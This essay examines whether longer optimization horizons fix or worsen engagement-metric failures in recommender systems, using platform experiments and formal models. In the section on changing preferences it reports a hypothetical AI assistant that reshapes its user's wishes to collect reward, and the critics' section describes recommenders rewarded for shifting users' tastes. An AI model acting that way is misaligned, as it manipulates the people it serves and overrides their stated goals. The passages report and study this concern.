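# Whether longer optimization horizons correct or worsen the failures of engagement metrics

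## What is an engagement proxy, and what does it mean to lengthen the horizon?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user of an online service sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video, songs in a playlist or products on a shop's front page. Most large services order these items by predicting what the user will do with them, such as click, watch or reply. Ranking by clicks alone tends to favour clickbait, meaning headlines and thumbnails that promise more than the item delivers. One proposed remedy is to optimize over a longer period, so that the system is rewarded when users stay for months rather than when they tap once. Critics doubt this remedy because a system rewarded for people's future behaviour may also be rewarded for changing those people. Much of the disagreement depends on what "longer" means and what the system measures in the meantime.

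### How a feed orders items

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many commercial recommenders share. The service removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough filter then reduces the remaining pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model scores each of these candidates, and the service shows the user the highest-scoring ones, often after a final step that breaks up runs of similar items. This dispute is almost entirely about the score, which is typically a weighted sum. The model estimates the probability of each of several reactions, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, and adds the results, usually together with other signals such as the credibility of the source.

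X, formerly Twitter, has published some of its ranking code. The code released in January 2026 predicts 15 reactions to each post, including likes, replies, dwell time (how long a user lingers), blocks and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the company left out the weight given to each reaction. Assuming the weights in a file from an earlier release were accurate, *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply 27 times as much.

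A hypothetical example shows how much those weights matter. Suppose users like one post with probability 10%, retweet it with probability 2% and reply with probability 0.1%. Its score, in units of one retweet, is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.027, or about 0.10. Users like a second post with probability 2%, retweet it with probability 1% and reply with probability 1%, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.29. The second post scores about three times as high with a fifth of the likes, and its score would be the same whether the replies were thanks or insults.

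Stray and colleagues define engagement as user behaviour that occurs during normal use of a service and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. An engagement proxy is such behaviour used to stand in for user value, which is how much better off the service leaves a person. Companies rely on these proxies because behaviour yields many orders of magnitude more data than surveys do.

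### Where the measures come apart

When someone taps on a headline about what a forgotten actor looks like now and closes the page four seconds later, the click counts in full, but watch time hardly increases. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a click is ambiguous because it carries no information about the experience that followed.

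Watch time fixes that case but fails in others. A man who meant to see one clip watches until two in the morning, feels awful at work the next day and deletes the app. His long session raises watch time, but his departure lowers retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) defines retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform, such as the number of people who open it on a given day or in a given month. Because retention is measured per person rather than per item, it is hard to attribute to any single recommendation. Some companies still pursue it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025) lists retention and time spent as TikTok's two key metrics.

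People also come back to things they dislike. A parent whose child's football club posts its fixtures only in a Facebook group might open the app every day but rate it poorly if asked. Stated satisfaction is what users report when a platform asks about a particular item ("is this worth your time?") or about the service as a whole. It can diverge from engagement across an entire platform. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

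Satisfaction is also hard to measure because few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with real answers at about 0.2. "Satisfaction" in a ranking formula is therefore often a rough guess at how a user would answer one particular wording of a survey question.

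The hardest gap is between satisfaction and user value, because people disagree about which standard to judge user value by. Moehring and colleagues choose users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences. They borrow the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes this as a request for more and refills the bowl, although the guest had been trying to eat better. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) adds a workable warning sign, namely that meaningful numbers of users regret their time on a service or report a loss of self-control.

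Even this standard leaves a problem when preferences change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more of that than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food and is sincerely content. The assistant served her well by her current wishes but betrayed her original ones, and following her for another ten years would not settle which wishes should count.

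### The recommender as a decision process

To say precisely what a horizon is, researchers write the recommender as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in sequence. It has these parts:

- the **state** *s*, what the system has on record about the user at this moment;
- the **action** *a*, the item it recommends;
- the **transition** *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next state *s*′ after that recommendation;
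- the **reward** *r*(*s*, *a*), a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *PrefRec* (2022), for instance, the state combines fixed facts such as age with changing ones such as how often the user gives likes. Such a record is always incomplete, because the user state determines the next reaction, and it consists of preferences, beliefs, habits and moods that no log contains. Recommendations can alter the user state as well.

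A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. A myopic policy picks whichever item has the highest expected immediate reward and ignores what follows. Most recommenders in use were myopic in this sense when Stray and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn a policy from the rewards its actions bring, can instead maximize a sum that runs into the future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

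$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here *R* is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the policy is myopic. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally, and because an endless sum of them can be infinite, authors who don't discount often stop after a fixed number of steps *H*.

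To measure how far ahead a given γ reaches, suppose every step gives a reward of 1. The discounted sum *G* then equals the first reward plus a discounted copy of itself, *G* = 1 + γ*G*, so *G* = 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 for γ = 0.9, the same total as ten undiscounted steps, and 100 for γ = 0.99. *POMRL* (2022) calls this quantity the "effective planning horizon". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* mentions that γ can also be read as the probability that the process survives each step, in which case 1/(1 − γ) is the expected number of steps before it ends.

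Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the tenth step carry about 35% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* offers a stricter measure, the step by which half the total weight has accumulated, given by ln 2 / ln(1/γ). This is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

Raising γ can also change an agent's choice and then change it back, so a moderately longer horizon can lead to a choice that both a very short and a very long one would avoid. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a path with successive rewards of 0, 50 and −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 0, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. If the alternative were an immediate reward of 5, a figure chosen here for illustration, a reward-maximizing agent would take the delayed path only when γ is between roughly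 0.11 and 0.89. Below that range, the gain is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate reward, and above it, the later loss cancels most of the gain.

A claim that a recommender "optimizes for the long term" also means little without knowing what counts as a step. If each step is one video, an effective horizon of 100 steps may end within the day. In a hypothetical session of 50 videos with γ = 0.9 per video, the first reward of the next day's session has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a system that learns from the time that passes before users return. It applies the discount only between sessions, because discounting at every request would leave later sessions with almost no weight.

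### Three things people call a longer horizon

**Summing rewards over more steps** is the change that γ or *H* controls. The reward itself can stay the same. For example, *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) aims for long-term engagement by maximizing the cumulative total of immediate feedback such as likes and dislikes.

**Replacing the label with a delayed outcome.** The model predicts whether a user will come back within seven days, instead of whether they will click, and the feed ranks items by that prediction. This doesn't require planning. The system can still be myopic, scoring one item at a time and ignoring later recommendations, even though its label covers the following week. The drawback is noise, because a user may see hundreds of recommendations in a week and any of them may have contributed to the return. The short-video system above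 combines a delayed outcome with a sum over many sessions.

**Judging product changes by longer experiments.** Longer experiments change how people at the company choose between ranking formulas, though the formula itself may stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues report that launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, while teams are also accountable for comparisons over 6 to 12 months with a holdout, a group of users who did not get the new features. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run holdouts of 12 months or more. The extra time can reverse a result. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group.

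Lengthening the horizon is distinct from changing *what* the system rewards. A feed that ranks the next post by a predicted answer to "is this worth your time?" has a new reward and a horizon of one step, while a feed that adds up clicks over ten thousand steps has the old reward and a very long horizon. Companies often change both together, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result. For example, moving from clicks to return visits delays the measurement and also measures a different behaviour. YouTube's 2012 move from clicks towards watch time was primarily a change of reward, though it is often cited in arguments for longer horizons.

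### The dispute in brief

Those who favour a longer horizon hold that bad recommendations eventually hurt the service. Clickbait gets the click but erodes trust, and disappointed users click less, visit less and eventually leave. A myopic objective omits these later losses and so overvalues the click, while a long enough horizon includes them. Users can quit, and Stray told Hendrix there is a pretty good argument that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is getting something out of it. On this view, a long horizon brings the company's metric closer to the user's own considered judgment, without anyone at the company having to decide what is good for people.

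Critics answer that a longer horizon also rewards strategies that a shorter one would not. Building a habit or shifting someone's tastes takes time and may reduce clicks at first, so a system is rewarded for it only if its objective extends past the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system must model, at least implicitly, how users change in order to maximize its reward over time, and that a changed user may simply generate more reward. Stray and colleagues raise the concern that reinforcement learning may find ways to make users more predictable. Return visits do not distinguish fondness from compulsion, and people whose tastes the feed has shaped will sincerely report satisfaction. A slow change in what users want is also harder for them to notice than clickbait, which they can recognize within seconds of tapping on it.

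## Why would a longer horizon correct clickbait?

The argument for a longer horizon is that the harm from clickbait shows up late, if at all. Someone disappointed by clickbait feels slightly less like opening the app the next evening, and a myopic score, which counts only immediate engagement, misses the lost visit.

Users learn to distrust lurid headlines, but this doesn't fully correct clickbait if the horizon stays the same. Cunningham (2023), in a note on ranking by engagement, explains why. Honest publishers choose the most clickable headline that is true, while dishonest ones choose the most clickable headline they can think of. Readers are more sceptical of juicier headlines, but some of those headlines are true, so people keep clicking. The most clickable headlines therefore remain disproportionately false even after readers have adapted. He compares this to selling apples only by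 their appearance, which would fill shops with attractive but bland fruit.

### The arithmetic of a lost visit

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A clickbait feed gets 1.2 clicks per session, and after each session the user returns with probability 0.93. An honest feed gets 1.0 click per session, and the user returns with probability 0.95. Anyone who fails to return is gone for good. With *c* clicks per session and return probability *p*, the expected number of clicks over the first *N* sessions is

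$$C_N = c\,(1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{N-1}) = c\,\frac{1-p^N}{1-p}$$

As *N* grows, the total approaches *c*/(1 − *p*), which is 17.1 clicks (1.2/0.07) for the clickbait feed and 20 clicks (1.0/0.05) for the honest one.

The honest feed takes 24 sessions to get ahead in total clicks. It collects more clicks per session from the tenth session onwards, because enough of the clickbait feed's users have left by then, but it still has to make up its earlier deficit. Clickbait leads by 13.91 clicks to 13.85 after 23 sessions and trails by 14.14 to 14.16 after 24. A company that compared the two feeds' total clicks over the first 23 sessions or fewer would pick clickbait.

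The same crossover appears with a discount factor. If γ applies once per session, the expected discounted total is *c*/(1 − γ*p*), and the honest feed has the higher total only when γ exceeds about 0.952, an effective horizon of 21 sessions. The calendar time a horizon covers depends on how often the user opens the app. Someone who opens it four times a day reaches the 24th session on the sixth day, while someone who opens it once a week takes five and a half months.

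### What the argument needs

The honest feed wins here because of how I chose the numbers would be one way to object, and it is a fair objection.

The result holds for other numbers only if the harm lowers the metric within the horizon and the company can distinguish the drop from noise.

Whether a longer horizon corrects clickbait depends on how much clickbait reduces the chance that users return. If it lowered the return probability only to 0.94, both feeds would end at 20 clicks, because the 20% gain in clicks would offset the 20% rise in the rate at which people leave, from 5% to 6% per session. At 0.945, the clickbait feed would end with 21.8 clicks and be ahead over every horizon, even if it disappointed or misled users.

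A metric excludes any loss that occurs after its measurement window closes. In the one- or two-week launch tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, only heavy users would reach the 24th session.

Noise is a problem even for very large companies. By the standard sample-size formula (80% power, 5% significance), distinguishing a return rate of 0.95 from one of 0.93 takes about 2,200 users in each group. But that compares two whole feeds. If only one of 100 items in a session is clickbait, and the harm shrinks in proportion to 0.02 percentage points, the same test needs nearly 19 million users in each group. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed way to find the ranking weights that maximize long-term retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and estimates from ordinary logs have biases that are hard to remove.

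### Experiments in which the sign changed

Facebook ran a test close to the comparison above, giving a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. The removals that mattered most were of the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items seen), but after two years they were less active overall. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both results from leaked documents and a 2023 book, don't give the size of the later decline, but its direction is what we would expect from the argument. A one-month test would have favoured the worse feed.

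YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos follows the same pattern. It reduced watch time at three weeks but had increased it by three months. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building that system, put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. This figure warrants some caution because YouTube published it in a post defending its recommendations, and companies have little motive to publicize a quality measure that kept reducing watch time.

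Notifications work in a similar way. Each extra one may bring a visit today, but it also teaches people to dismiss the next one. Yan points out in *Push Notifications* that an annoyed user may turn notifications off altogether, so the service permanently loses a way to reach them. Facebook ran a year-long experiment in which it sent only a few notifications. Visits fell at first, then gradually recovered and ended higher than under the usual policy, according to a post by Meta's data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (exde601e, 2023). They also reported that user satisfaction rose, but the quoted passage includes no effect sizes.

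Instagram's result is weaker evidence than Facebook's. Its engineers replaced a model that predicted clicks on notifications with one that estimated how much difference each notification would make. Meta (2022) reported that this substantially cut the number of notifications sent, with no decline in engagement. No effect changed sign; many of the clicks came from people who would have opened the app anyway, and a better causal estimate can reveal that without a longer horizon.

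A similar mechanism operates in advertising, where showing another poor ad brings in money now but teaches users to ignore later ads. Hohnhold and others (2015) studied this learned inattention at Google, and exde601e compares the company's long-term research on ad placement to the notification test.

Pinterest users browse and save images called Pins. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (He, He et al., 2026) describes a final ranking step that keeps similar Pins apart. Its first version, launched in 2021, used a determinantal point process, a method that weighs each item's relevance against its similarity to the others in the set. When engineers removed the diversity step, the effect on saves was positive on the first day but negative by the second week, and sessions became shorter. In a test that removed the 2021 method specifically, a measure of time spent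 fell by more than 2% after the first week.

Pinterest's engineers also noticed that users who see a narrower feed engage with narrower content, and that the system then learns from that engagement to narrow the feed further. Training data logged from such a feed would make the demand for variety look smaller than it is.

The delays in these cases range from under two weeks at Pinterest to somewhere between one month and two years for Facebook's quality terms. Only a test longer than most product teams would tolerate would have caught them all. In each reversal, people ran an experiment, saw the delayed cost and adjusted the ranking or the sending rule by hand. No recommender discovered the cost by planning ahead. The cases are therefore good evidence that delayed costs exist, but weaker evidence that a learning system with a high discount factor would find them.

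### YouTube's two attempts

YouTube's 2012 switch from clicks to watch time is the most famous example but one of the least clear, because it mainly changed the reward. That March, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) told creators that videos which kept people watching would appear more prominently. A later post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, explained that the old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks. The new one favoured videos that increased viewing time "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". The switch therefore also lengthened the horizon somewhat, to the viewing session.

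Goodrow recalled an immediate 20% drop in views, while watch time across the site rose immediately, according to the 2012 post. If both are right, the two metrics moved in opposite directions, and neither showed a short-run loss turning into a long-run gain. The rise in watch time is in some doubt, however. According to a 2012 Softpedia news report, *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, total time on the site fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95.

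Cunningham and colleagues credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention and cite Goodrow's 2021 post, but the post contains no such finding. YouTube also told the press that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the switch, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. But the site was growing fast and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of that growth came from the new ranking.

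The second attempt came closer to a recommender that plans. By early 2019 YouTube was using an algorithm called Reinforce, which applied reinforcement learning to recommendations. Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, told a conference that February, "We can really lead the users towards a different state," rather than recommending what they already knew. The New Statesman, which took the quotation from the New York Times, described the aim as expanding users' tastes so they would spend more time on the site.

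Chen's remark fits the hopeful argument well. A viewer who gets forty videos about the same football club may tire of the site, whereas one who discovers cooking has another reason to visit. Only a system that optimizes for later sessions would risk showing the first cooking video. A later paper of hers, listed on Google Research's page *Minmin Chen*, takes up this idea and identifies serendipity as a quality that changes user states and improves long-term user experience. But a system that gains by leading people into new states may also gain by leading them into bad ones.

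### What creators make next

Clickbait can do delayed harm through creators as well as viewers. If it attracts an audience, creators will make more of it, and the feed will have less of anything else to show. Cunningham believes, though he admits he is speaking loosely, that Facebook damaged its own supply of content in this way. It let copied posts proliferate, and good creators took their work to Instagram, YouTube and elsewhere.

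Lada, Liu and colleagues developed the argument at Facebook in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022). Their model has two viewers, two producers and two periods, and each viewer sees one item per period. Producer 1 makes the more enjoyable item but will make nothing in the second period whatever happens. Producer 2 will make a second item if at least one viewer engages with Producer 2's first.

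Suppose producer 1's item is worth 0.9 to each viewer, each of producer 2's items is worth 0.6, and the second period counts for 0.8 as much as the first. A myopic feed shows both viewers producer 1's item, for a total of 1.8, and has nothing to show in the second period. A feed that looks one period ahead shows one of them producer 2's item instead, which yields 0.9 + 0.6 now and 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.6) later, when both viewers see producer 2's new item, for a total of 2.46. Even the viewer who first got the less valuable item ends up better off, with 1.08 instead of 0.9. With these values, looking ahead gives the higher total as long as the weight on the second period exceeds 0.25.

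To measure how much producers respond to encouragement, Lada and colleagues picked 2% of them at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than another random 2%, but they posted only 0.19% more. When the researchers split producers by the feature that best predicted the response, one group increased its posting by about 1.5% and the other by 0.11%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Facebook used a model of these differences to favour the responsive producers in its ranking.

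The experiment measured how much people posted, which doesn't show whether the posts got better. Lada and colleagues suggest extending the method to the quality of posts, which the case against clickbait would require. They do identify a harm that an ordinary long-term holdout would miss. When a company gives two groups of viewers different rankings, both groups still see content from the same pool of creators, so any change in what creators make reaches both groups and cancels out of the comparison, however long the test runs.

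### More use, or more value?

Most of these experiments measured how much people used the platform. Facebook's quality holdout measured activity, YouTube's tabloid test measured watch time, Pinterest measured saves and time, and Lada and colleagues measured likes, comments and posts. These results show that a short test can mislead a company about its own long-run interest, but not whether people were better off, and it is disputed whether return visits can measure that. Facebook's notification test is a partial exception, because Facebook reported satisfaction as well as use.

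The clearest direct measurement of user value comes from a nine-year experiment in which Facebook kept ads out of the news feeds of a random subset of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared what Facebook was worth to 53,083 users with and without ads. Users put a price on giving up the service, under rules that made an honest answer the best one. The two groups' valuations did not differ significantly, even though many people find ads annoying and the experiment ran far longer than any product test.

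Satisfaction surveys often have the same difficulty. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking, with a six-month holdout for comparison, and found no difference in general well-being. Null results like this don't prove that rankings have no effect on people, but they mean a company trying to optimize for long-term value will have trouble telling whether it has succeeded.

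Some harmful material also fails the most basic of the three conditions, because it doesn't drive users away. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics. Removing low-quality content usually helps retention, but removing sensitive content often hurts it, and surveyed users are frequently fairly positive about the sensitive posts that the platform wants to remove. If he is right, a longer horizon would reduce clickbait but leave the amount of abuse unchanged or increase it.

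Goodrow disputed part of this picture for YouTube. He wrote that most viewers don't want recommendations of "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking the site's rules, and that the company had no evidence that such videos were more engaging on average. But he conceded that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. To address this, YouTube had human evaluators judge videos against written guidelines, regardless of what viewers did after watching them. It then trained classifiers on those judgements and demoted the videos they flagged. After YouTube began doing this in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

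## When does coming back show that users are better off?

YouTube's evaluators could judge a video without considering what viewers did next, but a company that optimizes for return visits has to assume that people come back because the service benefited them. The best-developed argument for that assumption starts from a model of why behaviour within a session is a poor guide to whether users are better off.

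### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones in the model. User value therefore means what System 2 gains from time on the platform compared with spending that time elsewhere.

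The user sees one item after another, and four quantities determine how the session goes:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth off the platform.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Diminishing returns enter here, because later items are worth nothing to system 2 once its interest ends.
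- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session begins with the items that system 2 wants, 1/(1 − *q*) of them on average, each worth *v̄* − *W*. After that, system 2 would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, and each one costs *W*. The expected utility *S* and session length *T* are therefore

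$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected utility would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

The table uses constructed numbers, with *v̄* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| *q* | *p* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

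A ten-item session can leave the user with a utility of 10 or 0, and the company sees the same session length either way. If the company kept raising *p* in the fourth row, it would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, because the user quits once *p* exceeds 5/6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can vary only moreishness, the content that maximizes session length leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

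Moreish content isn't always bad for people. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, utility and session length can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge when users aren't acting on impulse, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Session length is a reasonable guide to utility when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

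In this model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a visit shows something session length doesn't: the user expects to gain at least as much as they would elsewhere. It doesn't show how much more they expect to gain, if anything. The user visits in every row of the table, including the one where they gain nothing.

### Reading utility from the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find this all-or-nothing decision unrealistic and model how often people visit instead. They expect a useful session to keep bringing someone back for a long time, and a merely gripping one to prompt a quick return and then lose its effect. Their tool is a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at time *t* is

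$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[ \alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right]$$

Here *μ* is a background rate, and each past session, at time *t*′, adds two boosts to it. On average, the session triggers *α*₁ further visits through impulse and *α*₂ through utility. *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how fast these boosts fade. The values of *α*₁ and *α*₂ depend on how well the session's items match two profiles of the user, one of what grips them and one of what benefits them. The key assumption is that *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂, so the impulse boost fades faster.

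In their simulations *β*₁ is usually 4 and *β*₂ is 1. Suppose the unit of time is a day, and compare two invented sessions. An evening of celebrity gossip triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse alone, and an evening of cooking lessons triggers 0.4 through utility alone. Right after the session, gossip adds 1.6 visits a day to the rate and cooking adds 0.4. The two boosts are equal after about 11 hours. After a day, the gossip boost is down to 0.03 and the cooking boost to 0.15.

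Over all time, though, each session triggers the same 0.4 visits. A company that only counted return visits would rate the sessions equally. So even in a model this favourable to the idea, retention as companies usually measure it doesn't identify utility, but the timing of return visits does. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a company could raise its number of daily users by making each session as gripping as possible, so that people keep returning on impulse.

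Their main theorem is that the parameters are identifiable, meaning that no two different sets of values produce the same pattern of visits, so a standard estimation method will find the right values given enough data. The theorem requires that the two fading rates differ and that the sessions vary enough to reveal every dimension of the user's two profiles. For at least one stretch of time, the feed must also stay the same no matter when the user arrives. Finally, what the feed shows can't depend on when the user visited before, a condition that is hard to meet for a personalized feed that learns from every visit.

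Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. Its estimates of the user's profiles failed when the two boosts faded at the same speed. That test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions, so a real company would have to pool data from people who behave alike, an option the researchers mention.

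A bigger difficulty is that the theorem separates a slow effect from a fast one, but the visit data don't show that the slow effect is utility. That interpretation depends on the assumption about fading. Agarwal and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people get bored with content that is only gripping, and they cite studies in which utility and long-term retention go together. They also state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. An earlier paper, *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), makes a similar assumption. In its model, the rate of use rises when the utility of what someone consumes exceeds a natural rate of decay and falls when it doesn't, although interest also declines with extended use.

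### When people return for other reasons

People may also come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, citing earlier research.

Habit is the most serious problem for the method. Suppose someone checks an app every night before bed. Each session strengthens this routine, and that effect takes ten days on average to fade. A useful session also makes them more likely to return, but that effect fades in one day on average. If these are the only two effects, the method will correctly separate the slow one from the fast one, but it will label the habit as utility and the usefulness as impulse because the habit fades more slowly. A feed that ranked items by this estimate of utility would promote whatever strengthened the bedtime routine.

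Notifications can also make a return look more deliberate than it was. A user might get into an argument under a post and come back two days later because the app notified them of a reply. That visit comes late enough to look like the lasting effect of a good session. The model has no separate term for such notifications.

The effect of poor alternatives is easiest to see in Kleinberg's model. With the same constructed values *v̄* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, but with *p* = 0.9, the unwanted part of a session averages nine items, the expected utility is 5 − 9 = −4, and the user stays away. If the user's friends then stop meeting in person and organize everything through the app, the value of time spent elsewhere, *W*, might fall to 0.5. The expected utility becomes 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, and the user starts visiting. A session of 14 items gives them 10 in total, whereas the same time used to be worth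 14 elsewhere, so retention has gone up while the user has become worse off. The visits show that the app is better than the remaining alternatives, but can't show whether those alternatives got worse.

Some bad experiences do make users less likely to return. Zou and colleagues surveyed two groups, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, about tolerance, their term for continuing with a recommended item after realizing that it isn't wanted. Respondents reported wasted time, frustration and less trust. In data from shopping and short-video services, more tolerance was associated with less activity. When a large video platform stopped treating this behaviour as full interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. However, people notice and resent these experiences, much as they do clickbait, and a comfortable habit may not produce that reaction.

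### Which behaviours predict a return?

Cunningham and colleagues collected the views of practitioners, who tend to find that active behaviour is a better sign of retention than passive behaviour. For example, a long comment is a better sign than a short one, and a repost with the user's own words is better than a bare repost. Bookmarking an item or following its author also ranks high. These findings come mostly from private experience rather than published evidence.

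Several companies also reported that, in long experiments, users came back less with a roughly chronological feed than with the normal ranking, which relies heavily on predicted engagement. In public versions of this test in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Yet large ranking changes have typically moved broad survey measures, such as well-being and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If use tracked well-being closely, a 20% drop should show up somewhere in these surveys, though an effect too small to detect could still matter across millions of people.

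Survey answers about single items might connect users' returns to value more directly. Some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Others did not report this. The results depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention, and the participants knew of no clear public evidence of the correlation.

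Meta has since published survey data. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people who had just received a video recommendation how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They gathered 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate samples whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests.

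The researchers then tried to predict who would watch more than a minimal number of videos the next day. A model that used people's past and same-day behaviour, among other things, was right 78% of the time. Adding their answers about returning raised this to 83%. Among people with little recorded activity, the gain was smaller, from 73% to 76%, but the model became noticeably better at ranking those likely to return above the rest.

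Adding the "worth your time" answer did not significantly improve the predictions. This weakens the case for treating returns as a sign of value, because the question comes closer to measuring value than the one that did improve them. But it doesn't prove that returns and value are unrelated, since each answer concerned one video, the model already had a good deal of data about each person, and practitioners at the workshop had found "worth your time" too low a bar to separate good items from very good ones. People answering the question that did predict returns were forecasting their own behaviour, so someone who checks the app compulsively could honestly answer "very likely".

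Bakhshi and colleagues also tested the measure in a live feed for 14 days. The system promoted videos when it predicted a strong intention to return and demoted them when it predicted a weak one. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and the margin of error was nearly as large as the effect. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The drop in complaints is better evidence of a benefit to users than the tiny rise in sessions, since people saw fewer things they objected to. The researchers say their results don't establish any effect on user value over a longer period.

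### Longer sessions and faster returns

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers looked for early signs that an occasional visitor would become a regular one. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became active on three or more days in each of the next two weeks, and the engineers trained a model to predict which ones would.

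Saving Pins and following one Pin to related ones were associated with becoming a regular user. More clicks than in a user's own past were also a good sign, but more clicks *per Pin shown* were a bad one. Light contact with many categories of content showed the same reversal, while deeper exploration of several categories stayed positive. The simple totals probably reflected how much people scrolled. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate, so these behaviours are useful but rough indicators of retention.

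Wang and colleagues then compared how long people took to return after longer and shorter sessions. People returned sooner after longer sessions at every cut-off tried between the two, from 2 to 38 minutes. At the 20-minute cut-off, the typical wait was about 2.7 hours shorter. The engineers describe a chain in which deeper actions lead to longer sessions, then faster returns, then higher retention, but they call the evidence "observational rather than causal".

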